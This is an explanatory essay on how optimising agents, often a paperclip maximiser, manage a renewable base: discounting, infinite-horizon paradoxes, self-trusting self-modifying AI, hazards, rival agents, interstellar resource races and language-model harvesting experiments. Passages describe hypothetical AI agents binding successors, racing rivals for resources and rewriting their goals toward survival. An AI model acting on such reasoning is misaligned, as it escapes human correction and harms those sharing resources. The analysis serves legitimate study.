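The agent with the moving window has good reason to bind itself to clearing the forest, because this would raise its output over the next twenty years from 1,000 tonnes to 1,435. It will spare the forest only while it can't commit, or doesn't realise that it will otherwise keep postponing the harvest. Designers who rely on a moving window to protect a productive base should therefore be wary of letting the agent sign contracts, or build machines that will carry out today's plan whatever it decides later.

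The commitment may also have to come from someone else. *Being serious about non-commitment* models a government as a series of decision-makers, where the later ones will drop the first one's plan unless the first binds them to it. In *Modeling myopia*, Fujii (2013) studies the extreme case, an owner of a non-renewable resource who can commit to a plan only for an instant, and suggests extraction permits as a possible remedy. For the hyperbolic agent, a permit that limited each year's harvest to the planned amount would let the forest recover without changing the agent's preferences.

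## An endless future without discounting

An agent with no deadline and no discount rate never consumes its productive base in a final burst of production, and it has no reason to aim for a base smaller than the most productive size. But online commenters have argued, from four premises, that such an agent would never make a paperclip.

1. The agent doesn't discount, so a clip made in a million years counts as much as one made today.
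2. Time has no end. In one commenter's version, an all-knowing being has told the agent so.
3. Whatever the agent holds, investing it in ships, factories or better designs leads to more clips later than turning it into clips now.
4. The agent always takes the option that leads to more clips.

Today the agent therefore invests. Tomorrow it faces the same choice with a larger base and invests again, and so on forever.

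### Why no plan is best

Suppose the base is 1,000 units, grows by 10% a year without limit, and the agent can turn all of it into clips in a day.

| Plan | Clips made |
|---|---|
| Use the base now | 1,000 |
| Wait 10 years, then use it | 2,594 |
| Wait 100 years | about 13.8 million |
| Wait 1,000 years | about 2.5 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Wait forever | 0 |

Waiting n + 1 years always yields 10% more than waiting n years. The limit of these improving plans is to wait forever, which yields nothing, so there is no best plan.

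The commenters' conclusion doesn't follow. Never making a clip is the worst plan in the table, so an agent that compared whole plans would rank it last. The fourth premise is flawed because "wait" is only the first step of a plan, and its result depends on what the agent does next. An agent that scores waiting by the best result it could still achieve afterwards will always wait, because waiting always makes a better result possible. The premises do show that "make as many clips as possible" doesn't identify any plan to follow.

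Predicting its own behaviour doesn't help the agent. If it knows that it would otherwise wait forever, it should use the base now and get 1,000 clips instead of none. If it knows that it will stop waiting in some later year, it should wait for that year. It should therefore stop in a given year only if it would not stop in any later one. But in that case, next year's agent should stop, by the same reasoning. No fixed policy satisfies this rule in every year. Lattimore and Hutter's agent with a two-step window could find a stopping date that all its later selves would keep to.

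### Wine, Purgatory and an apple

Philosophers know this problem from a puzzle about wine, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes from a 1983 article by John Pollock. Ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves forever. Any date is too early to drink it because it would be better later, but never drinking it wastes the bottle.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, add a version in which waiting is painful. Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening, and every evening after that, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. He could stop after a hundred deals and have two hundred days in Heaven, but he accepts every offer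 and so spends eternity in Hell. His mistake, they argue, is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

Their harder case doesn't involve that mistake. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve can eat any finite number without penalty, but if she eats infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden, and she values staying more than any amount of apple. If she eats finitely many of the other pieces, she can add piece 1 without penalty. If she eats infinitely many of the others, she has to leave anyway, so she may as well eat piece 1 too. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she eats them all and has to leave the Garden.

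Arntzenius and colleagues reply that if Eve chooses all the pieces at once, rationality doesn't require her to take a given piece, even if taking it is better whatever she does with the others. The principle that she must take it is safe only with finitely many options, where some combination has to be the best. If she decides piece by piece, and no decision can influence a later one, they accept that she must take every piece. They blame the outcome on her inability to bind herself, not on her reasoning. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) traces this defence's surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and rejects it.

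The clip maker is better placed than Eve because using up the base ends the sequence of choices. It can always get a good result by acting, though never the best one.

### An agent that trusts its successors

An agent can also put off a task forever even when it gains nothing by waiting. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe this "procrastination paradox" in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their agent wants to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing and face the same choice again. It reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that it will do so later. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it can do nothing now. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button.

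The paradox came out of work on AI systems that rewrite themselves. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff modelled agents that approve building successors much like themselves. Suppose such an agent acts only on what it can prove. To approve a successor that uses the same rules of proof, it must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out, because a consistent system can prove "if A is provable, then A is true" only when it can already prove A.

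*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) illustrates how awkward this is with a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems by the machine's own rules. When the assistant reports a proof that would license some action, the machine still can't act until it has checked the proof line by line, although it knows how the check will turn out.

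An agent that doesn't trust its successors can't approve even an obviously safe change to itself, but it does press the button, because it can't prove that waiting is safe. An agent that fully trusts its successors can approve the safe change, but it can also justify endless delay. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an infinite chain of theories, each of which proves the next one sound. Such theories can be true only of number systems that contain extra "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones. In such a system, the statement that the agent presses the button at some step can be true even though the agent presses it at no ordinary step.

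Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial repairs. One gives each successor a slightly weaker theory than its maker had, which works but allows only a fixed number of rewrites, such as seven. The other allows an endless chain but limits trust to claims that a finite record could refute, such as "the AI does not destroy the world before a given date". No finite record of inaction can refute "the agent eventually presses the button", so this repair doesn't cover that claim. It can cover a claim about a discounted total, because the rewards after any date can add at most a known amount, which shrinks as the date gets later.

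### Ways out and what they cost

Discounting is also the usual reply to the argument about clips, but it works less well there. A linear agent still waits forever if its discount rate is below the base's growth rate, and if growth kept accelerating, it would eventually exceed any constant discount rate. One commenter also objects that choosing a discount rate to make the problem tractable changes what the agent wants, since it originally valued early and late clips equally. This objection doesn't apply to a rate that reflects something real, such as a yearly risk of destruction, because the agent then discounts late clips for the chance that it never makes them.

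Another reply is that the universe will end. The agent's best plan is then to build first and produce at the end, though with a trillion years left it may not make a clip until the last decade. The reply also requires the agent to be certain of the end date. Suppose it gives a one-in-a-million chance that the universe will continue past that date. On the expected last day, it can turn its base into clips or keep the base in case time goes on. Another 145 years of growth would make the base over a million times larger, so keeping it gives more clips on average.

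The value of clips may have a ceiling. If the agent values c clips at c/(c + 1,000,000), the value approaches 1 but never reaches it. Starting from 1,000 units, the agent comes within 1% of the ceiling after 121 years and within a millionth after 218. There is still no best year to stop, but stopping in year 218 loses almost nothing. With the ceiling, even a discount rate of 0.01% a year produces a best year to stop, at about year 144.

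A ceiling on utility changes the agent's goal, since the agent then hardly cares whether it makes a trillion clips or a thousand trillion. Arntzenius and colleagues would also rather not impose such ceilings on rational agents in general. They imagine Methuselah, who would prefer any chance of a longer life, however small, to a certain dollar if the extra life were long enough. His preferences seem coherent, and no bounded utility function can represent them.

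Finally, the agent could choose a good date to stop and stick to it. Any date is arbitrary, because the next one is better. "Pick a large number" is useful advice when value has a ceiling, but Arntzenius and colleagues say that without one the agent can only rank its options, and no number counts as large enough. The agent also has to bind itself, because if it plans to stop in year 200, it will find in year 200 that year 201 is better. It might build a machine that it cannot stop, which converts the base on the chosen date.

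Leaving the stopping date to chance doesn't provide a best plan either. If the agent has a 5% chance of stopping each year, it is practically certain to stop eventually, and its expected number of clips is infinite because the base grows faster than the chance of still waiting shrinks. That infinite average comes entirely from very rare, very long waits, and the agent has a better than even chance of ending with 3,452 clips or fewer. A 4% chance of stopping each year would do better still.

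### A base that stops growing

Each of these replies changes the goal, requires certainty about the end, or leaves the date arbitrary. A stronger reply is to reject the third premise, because no real base can grow at 10% a year forever. The plantation and the factory with diminishing returns each have a most productive size, and a patient agent that keeps expanding the base beyond that size gives up clips and also lowers its output.

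The paradox disappears because the agent can keep harvesting forever, so skipping a year's harvest at 500 tonnes is a real loss. A limit on growth wouldn't remove the paradox by itself. If the agent could fell the plantation only once, it would still have no best date to do so, because the forest keeps growing towards 1,000 tonnes without reaching it.

Without discounting, every sustainable plan yields an infinite total over an endless future. Fifty tonnes a year and 47 tonnes a year both add up to infinity, so an agent that compares totals can't rank one above the other.

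In 1965 the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed the overtaking criterion, which avoids this problem by comparing running totals instead of final ones. One plan is better than another if its running total pulls ahead at some date and stays ahead. Suppose the agent starts with the full plantation. Cutting it to 375 tonnes gives 125 more tonnes at the start than cutting it to 500, but the 500-tonne forest then yields about 3.1 tonnes more every year, so its running total catches up in year 40 and leads from then on. Catching up with a 499-tonne forest takes 5,000 years, but after that the 500-tonne forest again stays ahead. Any plan that permanently keeps the forest away from 500 tonnes eventually falls behind, so harvesting the maximum sustainable yield forever is best.

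*Patient Preferences, Intergenerational Equity and the Precautionary Principle* (Khan and Stinchcombe, 2014) proves a similar result for any fishery with a limited carrying capacity and a growth curve that flattens as the stock rises. From any starting stock above zero, a fully patient manager ends up with the largest sustainable yield. If the stock is too small, the manager stops fishing until it recovers. Recovery takes a finite time, so the catch lost while waiting doesn't matter over an endless future.

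Vauban, Louis XIV's defence minister, made an early calculation of this kind in the late 1600s. He complained that the French were over-exploiting their forests. A replanted forest took almost a century to become productive and two centuries to become fully productive. He added up the costs and benefits without discounting and concluded that only the state and the church could wait that long.

### Where the criteria fail

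Comparing plans by overtaking still yields no best plan if the agent's base grows without limit. If its machines multiply at 10% a year and never wear out, a plan that builds for one year longer overtakes the shorter plan about ten and a half years after the shorter one starts making clips. A plan that builds for yet another year later overtakes that one, and so on.

The mathematician David Gale showed in 1967 that the same problem can arise when the base doesn't grow. In his example, someone has a cake of fixed size, endless days to eat it and diminishing returns from eating on any one day. If a plan gives one day more cake than another, evening out the two improves it. But the only way to divide a finite cake equally among endless days is to eat nothing every day.

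The agent's 1,000 tonnes of ore pose the same problem as the cake. Suppose the agent values each year's output at its square root. The ore is then worth 100 if spread evenly over ten years, 1,000 over a thousand years, and 10,000 over a hundred thousand years. But if it is spread evenly over all time, it is worth nothing, because each year's share is zero. An agent that values output linearly doesn't have this problem, because every plan that eventually uses all the ore gives the same total.

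A simpler criterion is long-run average reward, the limit of total reward divided by elapsed time. In the plantation, it also favours holding 500 tonnes, which gives an average of 50 tonnes a year. But a plan that harvests nothing for a million years and then takes 50 tonnes a year has the same long-run average. An agent that cares only about this average therefore loses nothing by delaying the harvest for a year. Like the agent with the button, it can repeat that reasoning every year and never start.

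If the base can't recover, all plans may have the same long-run average. In an example that Khan and Stinchcombe take from earlier work, an agent builds for as many steps as it likes, collects one unit per step for the same number of steps, and then gets nothing more. With a known deadline, it should build for half the time and collect for the other half, which gives an average of half a unit per step. With no deadline, every plan has a long-run average of zero, including never collecting.

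The mathematician David Blackwell introduced a stricter test in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best at every discount factor close enough to 1. This test penalises delay without committing the agent to a particular discount rate. Starting the harvest now and starting it in a million years give the same long-run average reward, but starting now is better at any discount factor below 1. Blackwell proved that such a policy always exists when the agent has finitely many states and actions.

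The plantation shows why that condition matters. If the agent can hold any fraction of a tonne, each positive discount rate gives a different target, slightly below 500 tonnes, so no single target is best at all low rates. If the agent manages the forest in whole tonnes, 500 is the best target at every discount rate below 0.02% a year. The test gives no answer for the builder with unlimited growth, because further building is always better once the discount rate is below the growth rate.

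### Giving weight to both the present and the future

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky turned these complaints into two axioms in 1996. The first forbids a dictatorship of the present, in which every ranking of one plan above another has a date after which nothing that happens could reverse it. Ordinary discounting breaks this axiom. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the agent prefers a forest of 375 tonnes to one of 500. If yearly output can never exceed 150 tonnes, nothing after year 80 could reverse that preference, even if the smaller forest then died and the larger one tripled its yield.

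The other axiom forbids a dictatorship of the future, in which no change to a finite stretch of years can affect the ranking. Long-run average reward violates this axiom.

Chichilnisky's own criterion satisfies both by adding a discounted total to a term that depends only on output in the very long run. In the plantation, the discounted part is highest when the agent holds 375 tonnes and the long-run part is highest at 500, so the agent should hold 375 for a while and then let the forest recover. Starting the recovery now reduces the discounted total by about 57 tonnes, while starting it in a hundred years reduces it by 0.4. The long-run gain is the same whenever the recovery starts, so a later start is always better. But an agent that never starts loses that gain, so there is no best plan, as in the original problem.

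### Patience and precaution

Khan and Stinchcombe accept the dictatorship of the future and ask what it implies when the base is at risk. They start with a society that will end at an unknown date, divide its expected total output by its expected lifetime, and let that lifetime grow without limit. The resulting preferences give no weight to any finite stretch of years.

In a real fishery, errors in counting fish and controlling the catch can combine to wipe out the stock. For a fully patient manager, the value of a steady harvest is its yearly yield times the chance that the stock never dies out. A plantation policy that yields 50 tonnes a year with a constant 0.1% yearly risk of extinction is worth nothing, because extinction is certain eventually. A safe policy that yields 10 tonnes a year is worth 10. If some policy with a positive average yield avoids extinction, no policy that leads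 to extinction in finite time can be best.

Under the same formula, the agent would still take some risks. It would accept a single 10% chance of losing everything to move from a safe 40 tonnes a year to a safe 50, since 90% of 50 is 45, which is more than 40.

Patience also makes research attractive. Suppose a new harvesting method is equally likely to raise the plantation's yield by 10 tonnes a year or lower it by 20, permanently. Adopting it without research loses 5 tonnes a year on average. If research can show whether the method works, the agent adopts it only when it does, and gains 5 tonnes a year on average. If the agent could instead reverse a bad result at a loss of 4 tonnes a year, adopting the method immediately would gain 3 tonnes a year on average.

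Khan and Stinchcombe use this model to interpret the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. They read it as a requirement to do enough research, before adopting something new, to be reasonably sure that the harm would be small or easy to reverse. But the preferences in their model set no limit on how long that research should take. A fully patient agent loses nothing by waiting, whether the study takes ten years or a million, so it needs some further rule, such as a very small discount rate, to decide when to stop.

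## Risk, unknown limits and rivals

A fully patient agent rejects any harvesting policy with a constant yearly risk of extinction if a safe policy is available. Often no safe policy is available, because lightning may burn the plantation however carefully the agent harvests it, or people may switch the agent off.

### Danger the agent cannot affect

Suppose a disaster that would end production has the same hazard rate, λ, at every date. The agent is then still producing at date s with probability e^(−λs), so a clip planned for that date has its usual weight multiplied by e^(−λs). If the weight already fell at rate ρ, it now falls at ρ + λ, and the central rule becomes

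h'(k) = ρ + λ

Danger that the agent can't reduce makes it harvest sooner. With a discount rate of 5% and no risk of fire, the agent keeps 375 tonnes of forest. If the hazard rate of fire is 5% a year, the agent keeps 250 tonnes, and at 15% it fells everything. Even with a discount rate of zero, it clears the forest once the hazard rate reaches 20%.

This assumes that finished clips survive the disaster. If a fire would destroy the clips along with the trees, an agent that counts clips at an end date gains nothing by hurrying, because a clip made today is as likely to burn as a tree left standing.

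The agent also has less reason to hurry if the disaster only damages the resource base. In *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010) studied a manager with a linear objective whose resource may suddenly switch to worse conditions, as when algae take over a coral reef. If the switch slows growth but destroys none of the stock, and its probability doesn't depend on the stock, the manager should ignore it until it happens. The stock will still be there after the switch, and the manager can harvest any excess at once.

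Their result for a constant hazard can be written as

h'(k) = ρ + λ × (1 − w)

where w is what one more tonne of base would be worth just after the event, in tonnes of clips made at that moment. If everything burns, w is 0 and the whole hazard counts as discounting. If the agent can still turn the tonne into clips immediately, w is 1 and the hazard drops out. Slow machines put w somewhere between, because the extra tonne would have to wait its turn.

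### Danger that the agent's own output creates

A thinned forest may be more vulnerable to storms and disease. The agent can then make disaster less likely by harvesting less. For a disaster that destroys the whole base, Polasky and colleagues derive

h'(k) = ρ + λ(k) + λ'(k) × h(k) / (ρ + λ(k))

The last term multiplies λ'(k), the change in danger from one more standing tonne, by the value of all the future harvests at stake. Because λ'(k) is negative, the term is too, and it gives the agent a reason to slow down even though the hazard itself is a reason to hurry.

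Suppose the hazard is zero in a full forest and rises to 4% a year on nearly bare land, following 4% × (1 − k/K)². The table compares this with a constant hazard of 1.5% a year, for an agent with a 5% discount rate. With no hazard, the agent would keep 375 tonnes.

| What the disaster does | Constant hazard | Hazard that rises as the forest thins |
|---|---|---|
| Kills every tree | 338 | 431 |
| Cuts the largest possible forest from 1,000 tonnes to 750 | 375 | 388 |

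The danger can lead the agent to keep either more or less stock in only one of these four cases, when the disaster kills every tree and the hazard depends on the stock. The direction depends on the numbers. An agent with a 10% discount rate, facing the same rising hazard, keeps 236 tonnes instead of the 250 it would keep without the danger, because it values future harvests less and so has less to protect.

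A higher hazard can also make the 5% agent switch from conserving the forest to clearing it. If the hazard on bare land is 10%, the agent keeps 475 tonnes. At 20% it is indifferent between keeping 500 tonnes and clearing the forest, because even at 500 tonnes the hazard is 5% a year and the future harvests are worth no more than the standing wood. Above 20% it clears the forest.

Polasky and colleagues show that, when the disaster only worsens growth, the agent always holds a larger base if it faces a hazard it can influence. This result depends on simplifications, including a constant harvesting cost and a switch that never reverses. De Zeeuw and Zemel (2011), in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, also find that uncertainty calls for prudence. They attribute the ambiguous results in other studies to different assumptions about the damage.

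### When the size of the hazard is uncertain

An agent may know that it faces a constant hazard but not how large it is. If it thinks 1% a year and 19% a year are equally likely, its discount rate for a short delay is the average, 10% a year.

The effective discount rate falls to 3.6% for delays of ten years and 1.1% for delays of thirty. After ten years the agent has a 90% chance of surviving if the hazard is 1%, but only a 15% chance if it is 19%. Most of the clips it can expect to make in year 10 therefore come from the low-hazard case, so that case largely determines the rate.

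Tannira and Bettencourt give a general version. If the agent's beliefs about the hazard follow a gamma distribution (a common bell-like or falling curve for positive quantities) with mean m, the rate at delay s is

ρ(s) = m / (1 + m × s / n)

A larger n means the agent is more certain. When n is 1, the discounting is hyperbolic, as described earlier, and as n grows without limit the rate approaches a constant. With a mean of 10%, the rate for a thirty-year delay is 2.5% when n is 1 and 5.7% when n is 4.

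An agent with no other reason to discount should keep 250 tonnes of forest at first and plan to keep 411 tonnes in year 10 and 473 in year 30. The discount rate falls with delay only because the hazard is the same every year. If a new hazard were drawn at random each year, surviving one year would give no information about the next, and the discount rate would stay constant.

### A threshold in an unknown place

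Hazard models assume that disaster can strike in any year, whereas a base with a collapse threshold, such as a minimum viable size, is safe as long as it stays above that threshold. According to Polasky and colleagues, Maureen Cropper analysed an unknown threshold of this kind in 1976, and in Eric Nævdal's later models the risk exists only while the stock is shrinking.

In such a model, a level that has proved safe stays safe. The agent can hold its forest there for a century at no risk, but it can learn about lower levels only by reducing the forest to them.

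Suppose the plantation has been safe at 400 tonnes, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere below that, and crossing it kills all the trees before the agent can salvage them. The 5% agent would otherwise cut the stock to 375. Cutting those last 25 tonnes would raise the plan's value by 2.5 tonnes of clips, but it carries a one-in-sixteen chance of losing future harvests worth about 940 tonnes. The expected loss is about 59 tonnes, so the agent should stop at 400.

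A wider safety margin means giving up more harvest. If the agent knows only that the forest is safe at 600 tonnes, cutting one more tonne gains it 1.8 tonnes, counting the wood itself and the extra growth of a less crowded forest. That cut also carries a one in 600 risk of losing harvests worth 960 tonnes, an expected loss of 1.6 tonnes. The agent should therefore cut that tonne and continue until the forest is down to about 583 tonnes, where the gain equals the expected loss. If the threshold is in fact too low to matter, stopping there gives up 11% of what the plan could have been worth.

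In this example, each safe step makes the next one riskier because fewer possible locations for the threshold remain. The chance that the next tonne crosses it is one in 600 at first, but would be one in 375 if the agent continued until only 375 possible locations remained. The agent would therefore be wrong to treat its clean record as a sign that it could go on cutting.

The agent can locate the threshold exactly only by observing the collapse. An earlier warning helps if the agent can still turn back, but this is harder when damage takes time to show. If the agent thins the forest by 10 tonnes a year and damage takes five years to show, it will be 50 tonnes past the threshold when it sees the first dying trees. It could instead cut in small steps and wait five years after each one, but at a 5% discount rate this would reduce the value of each postponed gain by 22%.

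The agent may also be able to experiment on a small part of the base. Suppose 1% of the plantation is isolated but behaves like the rest. The agent, now holding 583 tonnes, would lose at most 14 tonnes of value by thinning that plot until it collapses. If this reveals the threshold quickly, the value of the remaining forest rises by at least 110 tonnes on average, mostly because the threshold is probably below 375. An agent that depends on a single climate or a single ocean has no separate part to test in this way.

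Greater uncertainty can justify either more or less caution. Polasky and colleagues cite a model by Nicholas Brozović and Wolfram Schlenker in which random shocks can push a system over its threshold. The best policy becomes more cautious as the shocks grow, but less cautious once they are very large, because restraint then does little to keep the system from crossing the threshold.

### Two rivals and one base

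A rival that takes part of the base resembles a hazard. If a poacher takes 5% of the standing wood every year whatever the agent does, the agent's target falls from 375 tonnes to 250, just as it would with a 5% hazard of fire. But most rivals respond to what the agent does.

In *The Great Fish War*, Levhari and Mirman (1980) modelled two countries that fish the same sea. They measured the stock as a fraction of its unfished size. If the countries leave a fraction L, it becomes L^α by the next season, where α is between 0 and 1. Each country values a season's catch at the logarithm of its size and gives each season β times the weight of the one before. Each bases its catch only on the current stock, ignoring what the other did in the past.

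Masoudi and Santugini (2014), in *Resource Extraction under Heterogeneous Growth in Demand*, restate the solution. A country increases its catch, q, until one more fish is worth as much caught as left in the sea:

1/q = αβ / ((1 − αβ) × L)

This gives L = q × αβ/(1 − αβ), both for a sole owner and for each of two rivals. Because the rivals take two catches from the stock rather than one, together they leave a share αβ/(2 − αβ) of it, whereas a sole owner leaves αβ.

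The figures below use α = 0.9 and β = 0.95, so αβ is 0.855. The last column extends the same calculation to ten rivals. *Fish Wars* works out the general case, including coalitions among the participants.

| | Sole owner | Two rivals | Ten rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of stock left each season | 86% | 75% | 37% |
| Long-run stock, as a share of the unfished stock | 24% | 7% | 0.01% |
| Long-run total catch, as a share of the unfished stock | 3.5% | 1.8% | under 0.01% |

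The difference between 86% and 75% compounds, so the two rivals end up with less than a third of the sole owner's stock and share a catch about half as large. This happens because each rival bears the full loss from its own restraint but gets only part of the benefit, even though neither is impatient or mistaken about the fish.

Masoudi and Santugini model two countries that share a fishery and whose demand for fish can change over time. If the countries cooperate, both fish less now when either expects to need more fish later. Without cooperation, the country whose needs will grow still holds back, but its rival fishes more because it expects less to be left. An agent that is visibly building factories may therefore provoke its neighbours into depleting a shared resource early.

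The rivals leave as much as they do only because of diminishing returns. Two paperclip maximisers with linear objectives don't have this reason to hold back. If each can clear the plantation in a day and expects the other to do so, neither gains anything by sparing a tree.

### When agreements hold

Rivals who remember past behaviour can threaten to retaliate. *The Great Fish War: A Cooperative Solution* (1982), a Caltech working paper, examines when such threats can enforce restraint. Cave's *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (1987) gives conditions under which strategies that depend on past behaviour lead to an efficient outcome in Levhari and Mirman's model.

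Suppose two linear agents with 5% discount rates agree to keep 375 tonnes of the plantation standing and share the 47 tonnes of yearly growth equally. Each agent's share is worth 469 tonnes today. An agent that breaks the agreement and fells everything before the other can react gets only 375 tonnes, so both should keep the agreement. With three agents, each share is worth only about 313 tonnes, so each agent would gain more by felling everything first.

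In general, n equal agents can sustain a base this way only if its yearly growth per tonne is at least n times their effective discount rate. Three agents could sustain a forest of at most 250 tonnes, and four couldn't sustain one of any size. Outside dangers also weaken agreements, because they add to the discount rate. With a 5% yearly risk of fire, even two agents couldn't sustain a forest of any size.

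The agents also have to notice cheating, or at least coordinate without being able to notice it. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) studied learning agents that could see neither the stock nor each other's catches. They found that the agents harvested sustainably in more conditions when they shared an arbitrary signal, such as the date, that let them take turns.

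Dividing the resource removes the need for trust. If two agents split the full plantation with a fence, each leaves 37.5% of its own half standing, and together they hold the same 375 tonnes as a sole owner. Each half is then worth 781 tonnes, compared with 500 if they race to clear the whole forest and split the wood evenly. Defending the halves is worthwhile as long as it uses less than about 14 tonnes a year per agent. Fencing doesn't work for a resource that moves between the halves, such as a school of fish.

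### Racing for unclaimed resources

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) considers civilisations that spread between stars by sending out "seeds". Each seed settles an "oasis" of resources, builds an economy there, and launches more seeds. He assumes nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first to land owns it. He also assumes that colonists differ in their goals and that the race lasts long enough for the fastest to dominate its leading edge.

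Colonists who use resources for anything but speed fall behind, whatever they value. Those at the leading edge turn each oasis into so many seeds, sent so fast and so far, that on average only one survives to settle another oasis. They would also use many more resources per seed to make seeds tougher. If one plain seed in a trillion survives, halving the danger per unit of distance lets one in a million survive, so a million tougher seeds would produce as many survivors as a trillion plain ones.

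In Hanson's model, even these colonists delay launching seeds. A colony puts everything into growth while its economy grows faster than the value of a launched seed falls with delay. When the two rates are equal, it spends all its capital on seeds. The same rule determines when a factory owner should stop building machines. Colonists are infinitely patient about investments whose returns keep pace with the frontier, but they discount returns that fall behind it.

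Restraint lasts only until a colony launches its seeds. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) expects frontier colonies to grow as fast as they can and ignore what happens to the oasis after the launch. They may also leave many resources untouched, since slow mining would delay them. The 1998 model also allows for large, quiet regions full of unused resources.

Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions fit at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. One assumption is that seeds must stop often to rebuild. If a single star system could send probes directly to every galaxy within reach, colonists wouldn't need to use up a chain of oases on the way. He also assumes that launching seeds uses up resources that the colony can't soon use for anything else. If the fastest useful launch takes only a small part of an oasis, a long-run paperclip maximiser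 could race as well as anyone, make no clips on the way, and keep most of its base for later.

Hanson argues that a strong central government could keep colonisation slow, but only if it acts early. While the home economy is still growing quickly, the government can send richer and more advanced expeditions to overtake anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth slows and enough varied colonists are far away and moving fast, threats from home no longer reach them in time.

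Settled territory is easier to protect. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take. An owner that is content to stay and values what the oasis will produce later could then use it sparingly, as a sole owner would, because no rival would take what it left. The colonists in his model mostly don't do this, because a long race selects for those who try to regain the frontier.

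### Competition that changes the goal

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that rivals could change a paperclip maximiser's goal as well as how fast it works. The earlier argument was that such an agent would keep its goal, but they point out that a different goal may bring it more clips if other agents can partly see its goal and treat it accordingly.

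Suppose the agent promises to share a forest with a partner. If the agent values only clips, it would do better to take the trees once the partner has spared them, so the partner never believes the promise. If the agent visibly rewrites its goal to give weight to keeping its word, the partner can trust it, and the agent may end up with more clips than it would have with its old goal.

Miller and colleagues then imagine extreme competition, in which many agents with the same technology need the same limited resources, a slight disadvantage is fatal, and the agents don't coordinate to limit the contest. Any agent that gives a little more weight to influencing others gains resources, so the rest must match it or die. The surviving agents end up with goals almost entirely about survival, and the former paperclip maximiser gives clips only a small weight. That weight would probably not reach zero,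 because the agent would have allowed only changes it expected to increase the number of clips.

Such an agent might make few clips while the contest lasted, but it would be using up the base on alliances, threats and defence, not conserving it. Even an agent that kept its original goal would have to do much the same to survive.

The argument is a chain of reasoning with small illustrative games, not a solved model, and its conclusion depends heavily on the condition that a slight disadvantage is fatal. That condition would fail if an agent could defend its territory with few resources. The agent could then survive being a little less competitive than its neighbours, and could use that leeway to keep a forest standing or to make clips.

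Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the agents might also stop the slide by agreeing to limit how much of their original goals any of them gives up. They could enforce the limit to some extent because their goals are partly visible. But an agent could cheat by showing a changed goal only to the neighbour it wanted to win over. An agent far more powerful than all the others would not face this pressure, and could keep its goal and its own timetable for production.

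## Experiments with learning agents and language models

An optimiser that understood its base and calculated without error would follow the rules worked out so far. Existing AI systems may not, and researchers have started to test them by giving them a renewable stock to manage. Most of the systems tested are language models, programs trained to continue text. An experimenter turns one into an agent by describing a situation to it, carrying out the action it writes, and then describing the result.

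An agent may use up a stock that it should have kept for several reasons. It may have a short horizon, giving later results little weight. It may value the future but miscalculate. If it shares the stock, it may distrust the other agents and take what it expects them to take otherwise. Or it may start well and drift into a bad habit during the run. The stock shrinks in all four cases, but each cause needs a different remedy.

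### One agent and a potato field

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested language models with no rivals present. At each step the model reads how many potatoes are in a field and replies with a whole number to harvest. The rest then regrow:

next stock = (stock − harvest + 1)^1.1, up to a maximum of 20

The tests used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024 that more capable models have since replaced. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps.

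The regrowth rule in *BioBlue* determines the best plan, though the paper doesn't state it. An agent can take about 5.8 potatoes in a step from a full field of 20, and the field will be full again by the next step. An agent that harvests everything at every step gets only one potato a step after the first harvest. An emptied field can recover, but only if the agent leaves the first new potato and all later growth alone for seven steps.

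In one run that *BioBlue* shows, the field starts with 10 potatoes. The best plan from there would be to harvest nothing for two steps and then about 5.8 potatoes a step, for a total of about 565. An agent that knew the run's length could also clear the field at the last step, for a total of 579. An agent that cleared the field at the first step and kept taking everything would get 109.

Neither model came close to a steady harvest from a full field. GPT-4o mini usually let the field fill up and then took too little. In the printed run, it ended up harvesting two, three and four potatoes in a repeating cycle, about half of what the full field could replace. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, which slowed regrowth. Pihlakas and Kuriakose reported no average scores, so the typical size of either error is unclear.

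The prompt may have encouraged caution. It stated that an emptied field would never regrow, though under the actual rule one potato comes back. The models were also instructed to avoid large variations in consumption and shown a separate penalty for them. The penalty was mild, since a model averaging three potatoes a step would have lost only half a point by harvesting five, while gaining two more potatoes. The prompt did not give the run's length, so the models had no reason to plan a final harvest.

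Impatience alone is a poor explanation for steady overuse of this field. The marginal growth of the stock rises from 10% a step when the field is empty to 44% when it is nearly full, so an agent that only wants potatoes should either keep the field full or empty it. Keeping it full is better at any discount factor above about 0.75, an effective horizon of only four steps. Repeatedly harvesting a half-grown field is a mistake at any constant discount factor.

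### Agents that learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learners don't read a description of the field. In the method that Barfuss and Mann studied, the agent keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each situation it can recognise. After every step it moves that estimate a little way towards

(1 − γ) × reward now + γ × best estimated value at the next step

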